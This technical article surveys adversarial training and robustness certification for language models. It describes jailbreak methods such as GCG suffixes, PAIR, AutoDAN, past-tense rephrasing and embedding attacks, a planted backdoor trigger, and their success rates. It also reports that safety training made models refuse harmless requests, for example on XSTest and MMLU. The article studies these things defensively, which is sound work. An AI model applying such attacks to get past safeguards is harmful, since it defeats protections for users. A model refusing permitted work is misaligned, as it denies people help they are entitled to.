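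In practice, R2D2 is an example-level penalty, because its loss depends only on the prompts in the pool. It looks like a worst-case penalty on paper because its search ranges over a region. But the whole training run contained 20,000 rounds of GCG, and there are about $10^{94}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens alone. By contrast, an interval bound limits the loss on every member of the region, including those nobody has tried.

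R2D2 still helped against GCG attacks, which succeeded in 5.9 percent of cases, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which generates jailbreaks in ordinary language, as would be expected if the model had learned mainly to resist the kind of suffix in its pool.

Searches have improved since 2024, and Chen and colleagues showed how much the results depend on search quality. Against Llama-3-8B with a filter for unnatural text, their search succeeded 88 percent of the time within 100 steps. When the search didn't account for the filter, success fell to 8 percent. A developer who trained against the weaker search would have found few failures to penalize, even though the model was just as vulnerable.

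### Signs that the region is too large

Loose bounds are the first thing to look for. For each claim, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) reports the largest radius it can certify and the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds. The true limit lies between them. A wide gap means the region is too large for the bounding method or the attack search is poor, but it doesn't show that the model fails.

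A developer can sometimes tighten the bounds without removing any texts. When Huang and Stanforth's team switched to embeddings that place synonyms closer together, the share of sentences they could certify rose by up to 33 percentage points with the same list of allowed synonyms. The old bounds were loose partly because the shape enclosing the word embeddings included so much space between them.

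Lost accuracy is a more serious sign, especially when the bounds are tight. Jia and colleagues had a gap of less than one point, yet accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89 to 81 percent, and the classifier could not fit its training data well. They suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might help, but their word lists also point to a problem with the region. A chain of allowed replacements connects "good" to "bad", although neither can directly replace the other. Such chains join 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary. A classifier that resisted every allowed substitution in every possible review would have to label reviews of good and bad films the same way. Training remains possible only because the penalty applies around actual reviews, which leave most of the chain uncovered.

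Long suffixes cause the same problem in chatbots. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens are enough to ask the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector that then classifies the prompt as harmless may be right, and a penalty for changing its classification would penalize it for interpreting the prompt correctly. The developer can shorten the suffix or, as with the password, correct the failure detector so that it evaluates the whole prompt.

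### What lies outside the region

A penalty over token edits suits failures that a small, local change can cause, such as a typo or a short string that works wherever it appears. The three-token trigger is an example, and a region of radius three around any ordinary prompt includes prompts that contain it. The developer would still need a bound or an estimate that detects 18 failures among $10^{17}$ prompts. If each position can take any token, the box for interval bounds has to enclose the whole vocabulary, and the bounds will almost certainly be useless. Smoothing can neutralize the trigger without finding it, but it does so by voting when the model is used, so the underlying model may still fail on the full prompt.

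Longer triggers lie outside these regions. The factors of RSA-2048, for example, would take up some 200 tokens even at three digits per token, far more than any radius in the work above allows. Adding more starting prompts helps little, since even a billion of them, each with its own three-substitution region, would cover at most $1.4\times10^{26}$ of the $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

The region also leaves out requests with the same purpose but different wording, such as the request to translate the instructions that contain the password. It can include prompts that need the opposite answer, because inserting "not" is a single edit.

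## Balls around token embeddings

A developer can avoid searching through separate texts by leaving the tokens alone and shifting their embeddings. Suppose a prompt has tokens $v_1,\dots,v_n$ with embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$. The region then contains every sequence

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Each token has its own ball of radius $\epsilon$. An adversary may move all $n$ embeddings at once but cannot add or remove any. The developer chooses only the radius, without looking at where the other tokens lie, whereas Jia and colleagues built their boxes around a list of allowed replacement words.

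### Searching inside the ball

The usual search is projected gradient descent. For a chat model, the adversary starts with a harmful request and a harmful response $\hat y$ that it tries to make more likely:

1. Set every shift $\delta_i$ to zero.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which moving each embedding raises the probability of $\hat y$ fastest.
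3. Move each embedding a small step in that direction.
4. If any $\delta_i$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, often ten.

In training, this inner adversary chooses the shifts while the model's weights are fixed. An outer step then keeps the shifts fixed and changes the weights so that the model refuses at the point the adversary found. This procedure approximates a worst-case penalty.

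### From text classifiers to chat models

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied such shifts to the word embeddings of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The raw input represents each word as a single 1 among thousands of zeros, so small changes to it make little sense. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020), which used the same method, explains that the shift comes from treating the loss as linear near the real embeddings. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the worst shift under that approximation is $\epsilon g/\|g\|$, which takes only one gradient computation.

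The purpose was to make classifiers more accurate on new text. *FreeLB* (2019) had the same aim and explicitly did not address security. It extended embedding shifts to the larger language-understanding models of its day, using no more computation than training with projected gradient descent.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether the method would protect chat models against attacks made of real text. Their main algorithm, CAT, uses three terms. Write $f$ for the probability the model assigns to a response, $y$ for the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that", and $(x_u,y_u)$ for an ordinary request and its answer. The loss is

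$$L=-\tfrac12\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful response less likely, and the third preserves useful behavior. The second term can fall without limit, and it tended to dominate training, which produced models that refused harmless requests. The researchers therefore nearly switched off each of the first two terms once that term's value was low enough.

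A second algorithm, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model with the original model $f_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h=2$. At that point, the trained model favors the refusal about seven times more strongly under attack than the original model did without an attack, and training does not push this preference further.

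The table shows percentages before and after training. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

| Model and training | GCG succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | PAIR succeeds | MT-Bench score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.1 → 7.5 | 97.5 → 90 |
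| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 97.5 → 95 |

Training made every model much harder to attack with GCG, but most of PAIR's ordinary-language jailbreaks still worked on Mistral. The gains depended on the embedding attacks. Gemma improved by only 2.5 points against GCG when it was trained with the CAPO loss but without those attacks.

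Individual entries are imprecise because each attack used only 40 requests. *MixAT* (2025) ran PAIR three times against the released Zephyr model, and the attack succeeded on 42.5, 17.5 and 5 percent of requests.

The method takes less compute than training against GCG, though it is hard to say how much less. Xhonneux and colleagues count 20 passes through the network to build one adversarial example in CAT, compared with 2,570 in R2D2, and about 700 times fewer passes over a whole training run. The difference in GPU time is much smaller. *MixAT* reports 128 hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on the same model.

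### Does the ball contain another prompt?

For the ball to cover a second real prompt of the same length, at least one token must have another token's embedding within distance $\epsilon$. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ as a share of the average embedding length, which we can call $m$. If two embeddings both have length $m$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, their distance is

$$m\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta},$$

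so the second is inside the ball only if $\cos\theta\ge 1-\epsilon^2/2$. For $\epsilon=0.05$ the cosine must be at least 0.9988, and for $\epsilon=0.1$ at least 0.995. Two embeddings at right angles are $1.41m$ apart, which is 14 times the larger radius. Even a pair with a cosine of 0.8, which is very similar, is $0.63m$ apart, or more than six times that radius.

The ball therefore very likely contains no real prompt except the original. There may be exceptions. Two tokens with very short embeddings can be close whatever the angle between them, and a vocabulary may include tokens that rarely occurred in training and have nearly identical embeddings. A developer can check by counting the tokens whose nearest neighbor is closer than the radius, which takes seconds on a GPU.

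GCG's prompts are outside the region because they add a suffix, and no radius makes the region include a longer prompt. If training on vectors in the region also makes a model resist GCG, that resistance has transferred to text attacks the region doesn't cover. A developer has to test for this transfer separately with each kind of attack.

This can fail with the three-token trigger. The region that allowed three substitutions contained 18 failing prompts, but a ball of this size around the same clean prompt contains none, because the adversary can move each embedding only slightly towards a trigger token. If the model responds only to the exact tokens, the search will find nothing and training will leave the trigger in place.

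Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the transfer is reliable because the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 across several versions of Gemma. At that correlation, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to four data points, which is weak evidence for using one attack as a substitute for the other.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that receives $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, the error under attack is at most

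$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

A larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the first term, so training on shifted embeddings can protect against attacks on the inputs. But the inputs in this model are continuous, and an attacker can change them by any small amount, so the theory leaves out the gaps between tokens. The formula for the trained model also implies that if the embedding matrix stays fixed, predictions shrink towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows, which makes the model harder to manipulate but eventually useless.

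### Moving the balls to other prompts

If each ball contains only one real prompt, the obvious way to cover more is to use more centers. The method in *MixAT* places balls around paraphrases of harmful requests as well as around the originals. Another model writes the paraphrases using 40 persuasion strategies, such as presenting the request as a question from a worried researcher. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the added region is

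$$\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

Half of the training batches use these balls and half use balls around the original requests. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on unshifted paraphrases, either alone or alternating with balls around the originals. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded.

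| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 100 | 90 |
| Balls around original requests (CAT) | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 70 |
| Alternating paraphrases and CAT | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Balls around paraphrases and originals | 15 | 25 |
| The same, with some GCG suffixes | 7.5 | 15 |

Paraphrases and balls protect against different attacks. On Zephyr, GCG still succeeded on 55 percent of requests after training on paraphrases alone, and PAIR succeeded on the same share after CAT. With balls around both paraphrases and originals, GCG succeeded on 12.5 percent and PAIR on none. The combined method cost about \$11, compared with \$20 for CAT, because it trained for fewer steps. Adding the GCG suffixes raised the cost to about \$80.

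The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous, the original Llama 3 8B answered 98 percent. It answered 48 percent after CAT and 40 percent after the combined training. Zephyr answered between 63 and 88 percent, depending only on the random seed used in training.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, chose the centers more broadly. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it the opening of a harmful response and sampled 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they kept the 16 prompts that worked best against the model they were going to train, then trained it with embedding attacks around those prompts.

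On Llama 3 8B, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 36 percent of test behaviors, compared with 88 percent after CAT and 77 percent after MixAT with GCG suffixes. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18, 93 and 75 percent. Both the diffusion prompts and the embedding attacks mattered. Llama trained on the diffusion prompts without embedding attacks still failed on 88 percent of behaviors, mostly under an attack that makes random changes to the prompt.

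Almost all of the advantage over earlier training comes from one attack, though, which uses the same diffusion technique that produced the training prompts. The other four attacks each succeeded on at most 13 percent of behaviors after CAT, 4 percent after MixAT and 8 percent after the new method. The diffusion attack still shows that balls around a fixed set of requests leave many readable prompts uncovered, but it is weaker evidence that the new training would withstand an attack from a different source.

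These papers extend the 2024 results to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but even the 2026 papers test models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may start out more resistant, and the increase in unwanted refusals may differ too.

### Choosing the radius

Developers choose $\epsilon$ by trial and error. Xhonneux and colleagues used 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3 with CAT, their text gives 0.1 but their list of settings gives 0.3. Even at 0.3, the ball around one embedding would contain another of equal length only if their cosine similarity were at least 0.955, so the larger value hardly changes the conclusion about coverage.

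If the radius is too small, training gives no gain against attacks with real text. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the method becomes training without attacks, which did almost nothing for Gemma. A search that cannot reach the edge of the ball gives much the same result. Xhonneux and colleagues move every coordinate by a fixed amount $a$ per step, so $T$ steps in $k$ dimensions cover a distance of at most $Ta\sqrt{k}$. Ten steps of 0.0001 in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions cover at most 0.064. Increasing the radius beyond this distance has no effect unless the developer also takes more or larger steps.

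Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps, so in practice they trained on whatever region the search could reach. A truly unlimited region would be infeasible, since an unrestricted embedding attack broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested.

A radius that is too large leads to refusals or lost ability, partly because training penalizes the model at points that no text produces. Standard benchmarks can miss this if they leave out the chat format used for users' messages. Xhonneux and colleagues asked Zephyr 5,700 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark in chat format, and it refused none before CAT and 217 afterwards.

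Such damage has causes other than the radius. Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 for six models and compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. CAT lowered Mistral 7B's win rate from 91 to 16 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 91 to 77 percent. They then added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, as their theory recommends. Vicuna 7B's win rate rose from 37 to 65 percent, and GCG's success rate rose from 13 to 16 percent of requests. But they had also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which may explain much of the improvement, since varying the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference.

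A developer who sees too many refusals should therefore vary the radius while keeping the loss weights, training data and number of steps fixed. They should also use several seeds and repeat the attacks, because results vary a lot between runs. Published sweeps of the radius don't help much. Xhonneux and colleagues say in their main text that a larger radius makes Gemma more robust and less capable, but their appendix describes the opposite trend.

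It helps to attack the trained model both inside the ball and with real text. If embedding attacks within the training radius still succeed, the model has not learned to behave well in the region it was trained on, and a larger radius will only make the task harder. If those attacks fail but rewritten requests succeed, the region doesn't include the prompts that matter. A larger radius is then unlikely to help, because it would have to be several times larger to reach even a similar token. The developer should add new centers instead.

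## Sets of prompts with the same meaning

An embedding ball of practical size contains only one real prompt, so a developer who wants to cover more prompts has to find them another way. Rewordings are an obvious source. The region around a known prompt $x$ is then its paraphrase class,

$$R(x)=\{x' : x' \text{ makes the same request as } x\}.$$

"How do I pick a lock?" and "What's the trick to opening a door without its key?" belong to the same class because they mean the same thing, although no region defined by a few token edits contains both. Penalizing failure over the class also seems feasible, since a model that handles a request well in one wording should be able to do so in another, but the main difficulty is deciding which prompts belong to the class.

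### Where a paraphrase class ends

A relation sorts prompts into separate classes only if it is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Similarity of meaning comes in degrees and is not transitive, so a chain of small rewrites can drift to a different request. Suppose a program accepts a rewrite if its sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole sentence, has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that of the previous version. Each rewrite can then turn the vector by up to 53 degrees, so two can turn it by up to 106 degrees, where the cosine similarity with the original is $-0.28$. Even if each rewrite preserves the request 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, ten rewrites in a row preserve it only about 60 percent of the time.

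Comparing every rewrite with the original prompt stops the drift, but the regions around different requests can then overlap. "How did people make Molotov cocktails?" resembles both a request for a recipe, which a model should refuse, and a history question, which it should answer. If both regions contain this prompt, no model can avoid both penalties.

Researchers differ on which changes preserve a prompt's meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, include putting every verb in the past tense. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied classifiers that recognize when a chatbot user is asking whether it is a robot or making a medical query. They changed tenses in the robot questions but not in the medical queries, where human annotators would have struggled with the task. They also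 inserted "not" into robot questions, because someone who asks whether you are not a chatbot still needs the same disclosure. In a medical query, however, turning "pain" into "no pain" could change the correct label.

Whether two prompts make the same request depends on which responses are acceptable for each. Requiring exactly the same set of acceptable responses would make this relation between prompts transitive, but it would exclude a French translation of an English prompt if the answer should be in French. The language may not matter if the model should refuse, so a developer has to decide such cases for each kind of failure.

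### Paraphrasers and judges

In practice, a developer can use a paraphrasing model to define the set of prompts that mean the same as $x$. The model produces a rewrite $x'$ of $x$ with probability $Q(x'\mid x)$, and the developer can sample from this distribution. The distribution will include some rewrites that change the request and leave out many that preserve it.

Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna 13B, a chatbot from 2023, to rewrite messages. It turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. Two annotators checked 50 rewrites of robot questions and 50 of medical ones. They judged that the original label still fitted 78 and 70 percent of the robot questions, and 88 and 74 percent of the medical ones, though they often disagreed about which ones. Both rated one rewrite as close in meaning even though it had changed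 a question about "you" into one about "it", and so no longer asked the chatbot what it was.

Prompts missing from a set are harder to notice. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares a direct translation of each harmful request with two paraphrased versions in 44 languages. For Olmo-3.1-32B, attacks succeeded on 9.3 percent of the direct translations and 11.2 percent of the paraphrases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 0.2 and 0.3 percent. In a request-by-request comparison, the models did worse on the paraphrases about twice as often as on the translations. But each request had two paraphrases and only one translation, which alone makes a rare failure about twice as likely to appear among the paraphrases, so the averages are better evidence. They show a modest effect that a test with only translations would have missed.

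A judge can remove some of the bad rewrites. The filter in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) keeps a rewrite only if a language-inference model gives a score of at least 0.75 that each version implies the other. It also discards near copies. Annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses two judges and drops a rewrite if either rejects it, which left 262 of 285. The judges did not have the tested models' answers, so those could not influence the selection.

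When the penalty depends on the worst rewrite, even a small rate of wrongly accepted rewrites matters. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts a model as robust on a question only if it correctly answers every accepted rewrite, with eight attempts from each paraphraser. If 2 to 8 percent of accepted rewrites were accepted wrongly, and the errors were independent, between 15 and 49 percent of questions with eight accepted rewrites would include at least one such error. Searching for the worst rewrite makes the problem worse because the search tends to find the judge's mistakes. *Hallucination-R1* also checks whether several judges agree, but this helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

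A judge that is too strict may reject rewrites with slang, broken grammar or an unusual tone, even though real users write this way. A judge also cannot produce rewrites, so in practice the region contains only those that a paraphraser or search has proposed.

### Regions around sentence embeddings

Casadio and colleagues enclosed rewrites in a geometric region instead. They used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, which they reduced to 30 numbers and fed to a small classifier. They compared fixed-size cubes around each sentence with boxes drawn around the sentence and several rewrites. Then they used the program ERAN to try to prove that the classifier gave the same answer everywhere in a region. The figures are percentages, and the test rewrites were mostly automatic misspellings and word changes.

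| Region | Robot questions: regions certified | Robot questions: test rewrites inside | Medical: regions certified | Medical: test rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Boxes around rewrites | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The small cubes were easy to certify but contained almost no new sentences. The boxes did better than cubes of similar volume because their shape followed the rewrites. But some of the test rewrites came from the same procedures used to build the boxes, so users' own rewordings may fall inside the boxes less often.

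Training inside the boxes used a worst-case penalty, with a search for the worst vector in each box. It raised the share of boxes certified by a more precise verifier from 11.7 to 45.1 percent for robot questions and from 61.6 to 82.2 percent for medical queries. Training on the rewrites themselves, which is an example-level penalty, left the share at 11.3 percent for robot questions and lowered it to 38.2 percent for medical queries.

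The embedding model may place sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues tried discarding rewrites whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.6 or less. With their smallest embedding model, this kept 99 percent of the word-level changes to robot questions, which included negations and deleted words, but only 67 percent of Vicuna's rewordings. The similarity score apparently depended more on shared words than on shared meaning. A certificate also covers any sentence whose vector lies in the box, even one with a different meaning.

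These certificates apply to a small classifier that could filter messages before they reach a chatbot. They do not cover the chatbot, which processes tokens and does not receive the sentence vector.

### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed how much a single change of style can matter. They took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each up to 20 times as a question about the past. An attack succeeded if GPT-4 judged at least one of the target model's answers harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives success rates in percent.

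| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

R2D2 was trained against GCG suffixes, but this did not protect it from requests rephrased in the past tense. The measured success rate of this attack depends on the failure detector. With Llama 3 70B as the detector, past-tense rephrasing succeeded on 65 percent of requests to GPT-4o.

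A single past-tense rewrite made GPT-4o fail on 57 percent of requests. If every request had that same chance on each try, 20 tries would have caused a failure on practically all of them. Since 12 percent still hadn't caused a failure, the failures must have been concentrated on certain requests. In most models, rewrites of requests about hacking and fraud caused failures almost every time, while those about harassment did so less often. An average over many requests can therefore hide requests for which nearly every past-tense rewrite causes a failure.

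Andriushchenko and Flammarion also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. The penalty generalized to past-tense rewrites of 50 other requests, but training on too many rewrites made the model over-cautious. When rewrites made up 2 percent of the training data, the attack success rate on the other 50 requests fell from 74 to 24 percent, and refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3 to 6 percent. With 5 percent rewrites, no attack succeeded, but the model refused 22 percent of the harmless requests. With 30 percent, it refused 61 percent.

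These models are all from 2024 or earlier. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B suggest that some newer models rarely fail on simple rewordings, but requests with both harmless and harmful uses remain difficult. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on five paraphrases of each such request. On average, all five responses were safe for 53 percent of the sets, all five were unsafe for 21 percent, and 25 percent had some of each. Small changes of wording can still change whether these models respond safely, although for some of these requests the wording may be legitimate evidence of what the user wants.

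### Training for the same answer

Consistency training penalizes a model for treating versions of the same request differently. *Position* (2026) states the general aim that a model's outputs should be equivalent when two prompts are semantically equivalent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this to pairs of a clean prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $\tilde x$, which makes the same request inside added text such as a role-play scenario. For each model, they kept between 830 and 1,330 pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one.

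They compared two losses. For the first, the original model $\pi_0$ writes a response $y$ to the clean prompt, and training makes that response more likely after the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{output}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

The other loss compares activations $h$ at every layer $l$ and at each token position $t$ in the text with which both prompts end:

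$$L_{\text{activation}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here the region is still a set of prompts, because no adversary alters the activations.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output loss reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on the ClearHarm benchmark from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. Averaged over two jailbreak benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time after training with the output loss and 38.1 percent with the activation loss. The model answered 75.5 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious after training with the output loss and 88.3 percent with the activation loss. Those percentages come from only 191 prompts, and Irpan and colleagues did not mix in examples of harmless requests to limit refusals.

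Because the wrapped prompts came from a fixed list, this was an example-level penalty. Drawing new rewrites at every step and averaging their losses would approximate a penalty on the average loss over the paraphraser's distribution. Training on the highest-loss rewrite from several draws would be closer to a worst-case penalty.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed target responses lead models to memorize the surface form of the training data. In their version, the current model writes its own response to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, given the clean prompt, then scores each token. Training reduces the average of

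$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

so it discourages responses that the original model would have been unlikely to give to the clean prompt.

When users suggested wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the models adopted them 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after training on fixed responses and 8.1 percent with the new method. The new method also blocked about 99 percent of jailbreaks on new requests, even though Han and colleagues trained an attacker separately against each model. It is unclear how much this improves on the older method, because their abstract gives 87 percent as the older method's defense rate, while their introduction gives the same figure as its attack success rate. Training on fixed responses could also damage other abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics score by 28 points.

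Agreement between versions does not guarantee a safe answer. In the 21 percent of *OpenSafeIntent*'s sets where every response was unsafe, a consistency loss might have nothing to correct. In the mixed sets, its effect would depend on which wording supplied the target. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by selecting clean prompts that the model already refused. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

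### Voting over rewritten copies

Semantic smoothing rewrites prompts at inference time and does not change the model's weights. Ji and colleagues' system rewrites each prompt in several ways, such as summarizing it, translating it or correcting its spelling. A small network chooses the kinds of rewriting to suit the prompt. The model answers each version, a judge labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the system returns an answer with the majority label.

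PAIR jailbreaks written for the undefended Vicuna 13B succeeded on all 50 requests without the defense and on 20 percent of them with it. When PAIR attacked the defended system directly, it succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent without the defense. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 86.9 to 84.4 percent. Summaries worked well because they can remove the fictional setting that makes a jailbreak persuasive. These results come from 2023 models, and attackers like the one Han and colleagues trained would be a harder test.

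The vote has no certificate like the one for random deletion, because nobody has a comparable formula for how much an attack can shift a paraphraser's distribution of rewrites. The rewriting can also introduce a failure, since the changes include switching to the past tense, which bypassed so many refusals.

### What a sample of rewrites can establish

With a fixed paraphraser $Q$, the probability of failure around $x$ is

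$$q_Q(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(M(x'))=1\big].$$

A developer can estimate it by drawing rewrites and running the model on them. By the $3/n$ rule, 1,000 draws without a failure put $q_Q(x)$ below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Another paraphraser can have a very different failure probability. If $Q'$ writes no rewrite more than $c$ times as often as $Q$, then

$$q_{Q'}(x)\le c\,q_Q(x),$$

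but $c$ may be enormous, or infinite if $Q'$ writes something that $Q$ never does.

Suppose a general paraphraser writes one past-tense question in every 1,000 rewrites, and the model fails on 57 percent of those and on nothing else. The failure probability is 0.057 percent, so the bound of 0.3 percent is correct, and 1,000 draws have a better than even chance of finding no failure. But if a paraphraser is told to use the past tense, the model fails on 57 percent of its rewrites. Here $c$ is 1,000, so the earlier bound gives no useful limit on this failure rate.

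The developer can reduce the problem by using several paraphrasers and asking them for particular kinds of change. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) distinguishes 26 types of paraphrase in six groups, including changes to word forms, syntax and vocabulary, and finds that the type can affect how well a model performs a task. Drawing 1,000 rewrites of each type would take 26,000 runs per prompt and give each type its own bound. A user may still write in a way that none of the paraphrasers would.

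### Triggers made of tokens and triggers made of style

This region is weakest against the three-token trigger. If the trigger's tokens form no meaningful phrase, a paraphraser that starts from a clean prompt will almost never write them in sequence, so in practice the trigger lies outside every clean prompt's class. A tolerant judge might accept the original request with three stray tokens at the end, but a search would first have to find those tokens among all the possible suffixes. Training on the paraphraser's rewrites therefore leaves the trigger in place, even if more of them are sampled.

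Semantic smoothing might still prevent the failure, because rewriting a prompt that contains the trigger will probably remove the trigger's exact tokens. But rewriting may preserve other effects of a strange suffix. Ji and colleagues examined paraphrases of 100 GCG prompts and found that 83 turned the apparent nonsense into a readable instruction, such as to answer in the form of a poem or computer code.

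A stylistic trigger can be much easier to find. Suppose the model fails on every past-tense version of a request, and 30 percent of the paraphraser's rewrites use that tense. Ten draws then have a 97 percent chance of including a failure, though the failing prompts may have no token in common. Planting such a trigger would test how well a penalty over rewrites removes it. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment is encouraging, since training on 50 requests also stopped past-tense attacks on 50 others. But a paraphraser that never writes in rhyme would miss a trigger based on rhyming verse, even if every rhyming version of the request made the model fail.

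## Choosing an input distribution

A paraphraser defines a distribution around one known prompt. To estimate how often a model fails in general, a developer needs a base distribution over everything the model might receive. Nobody can observe future inputs, so the developer has to construct this distribution. The same model can have very different failure probabilities under different base distributions.

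### What a distribution has to specify

In practice, a base distribution is a procedure that turns random numbers into prompts, and it must determine their length as well as their content. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing uniformly among all prompts of up to 2,000 tokens would produce a full-length prompt 99.998 percent of the time, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000. A trigger that works only in short prompts would then almost never cause a failure. The developer can avoid this by drawing the length first and then the tokens. Length also affects the failure rate directly. The three-token trigger can start at 18 positions in a 20-token prompt and at 1,998 positions in a 2,000-token prompt, so a random prompt of the longer length is about 111 times as likely to contain it.

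In a conversation, later inputs contain the model's own earlier replies, so the procedure must also specify how the user responds to them. For an agent that browses the web or runs code, the procedure must specify what the agent's tools return. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, agreed that a practical method would have to handle all this, which he called "scarily ambitious".

Chance can also enter through the outputs, if the model samples its tokens instead of always picking the top-scoring one. Hilton treats those choices as extra random bits drawn along with the prompt. If $r$ stands for these bits, the failure probability becomes

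$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;r}\big[C(M(x,r))=1\big].$$
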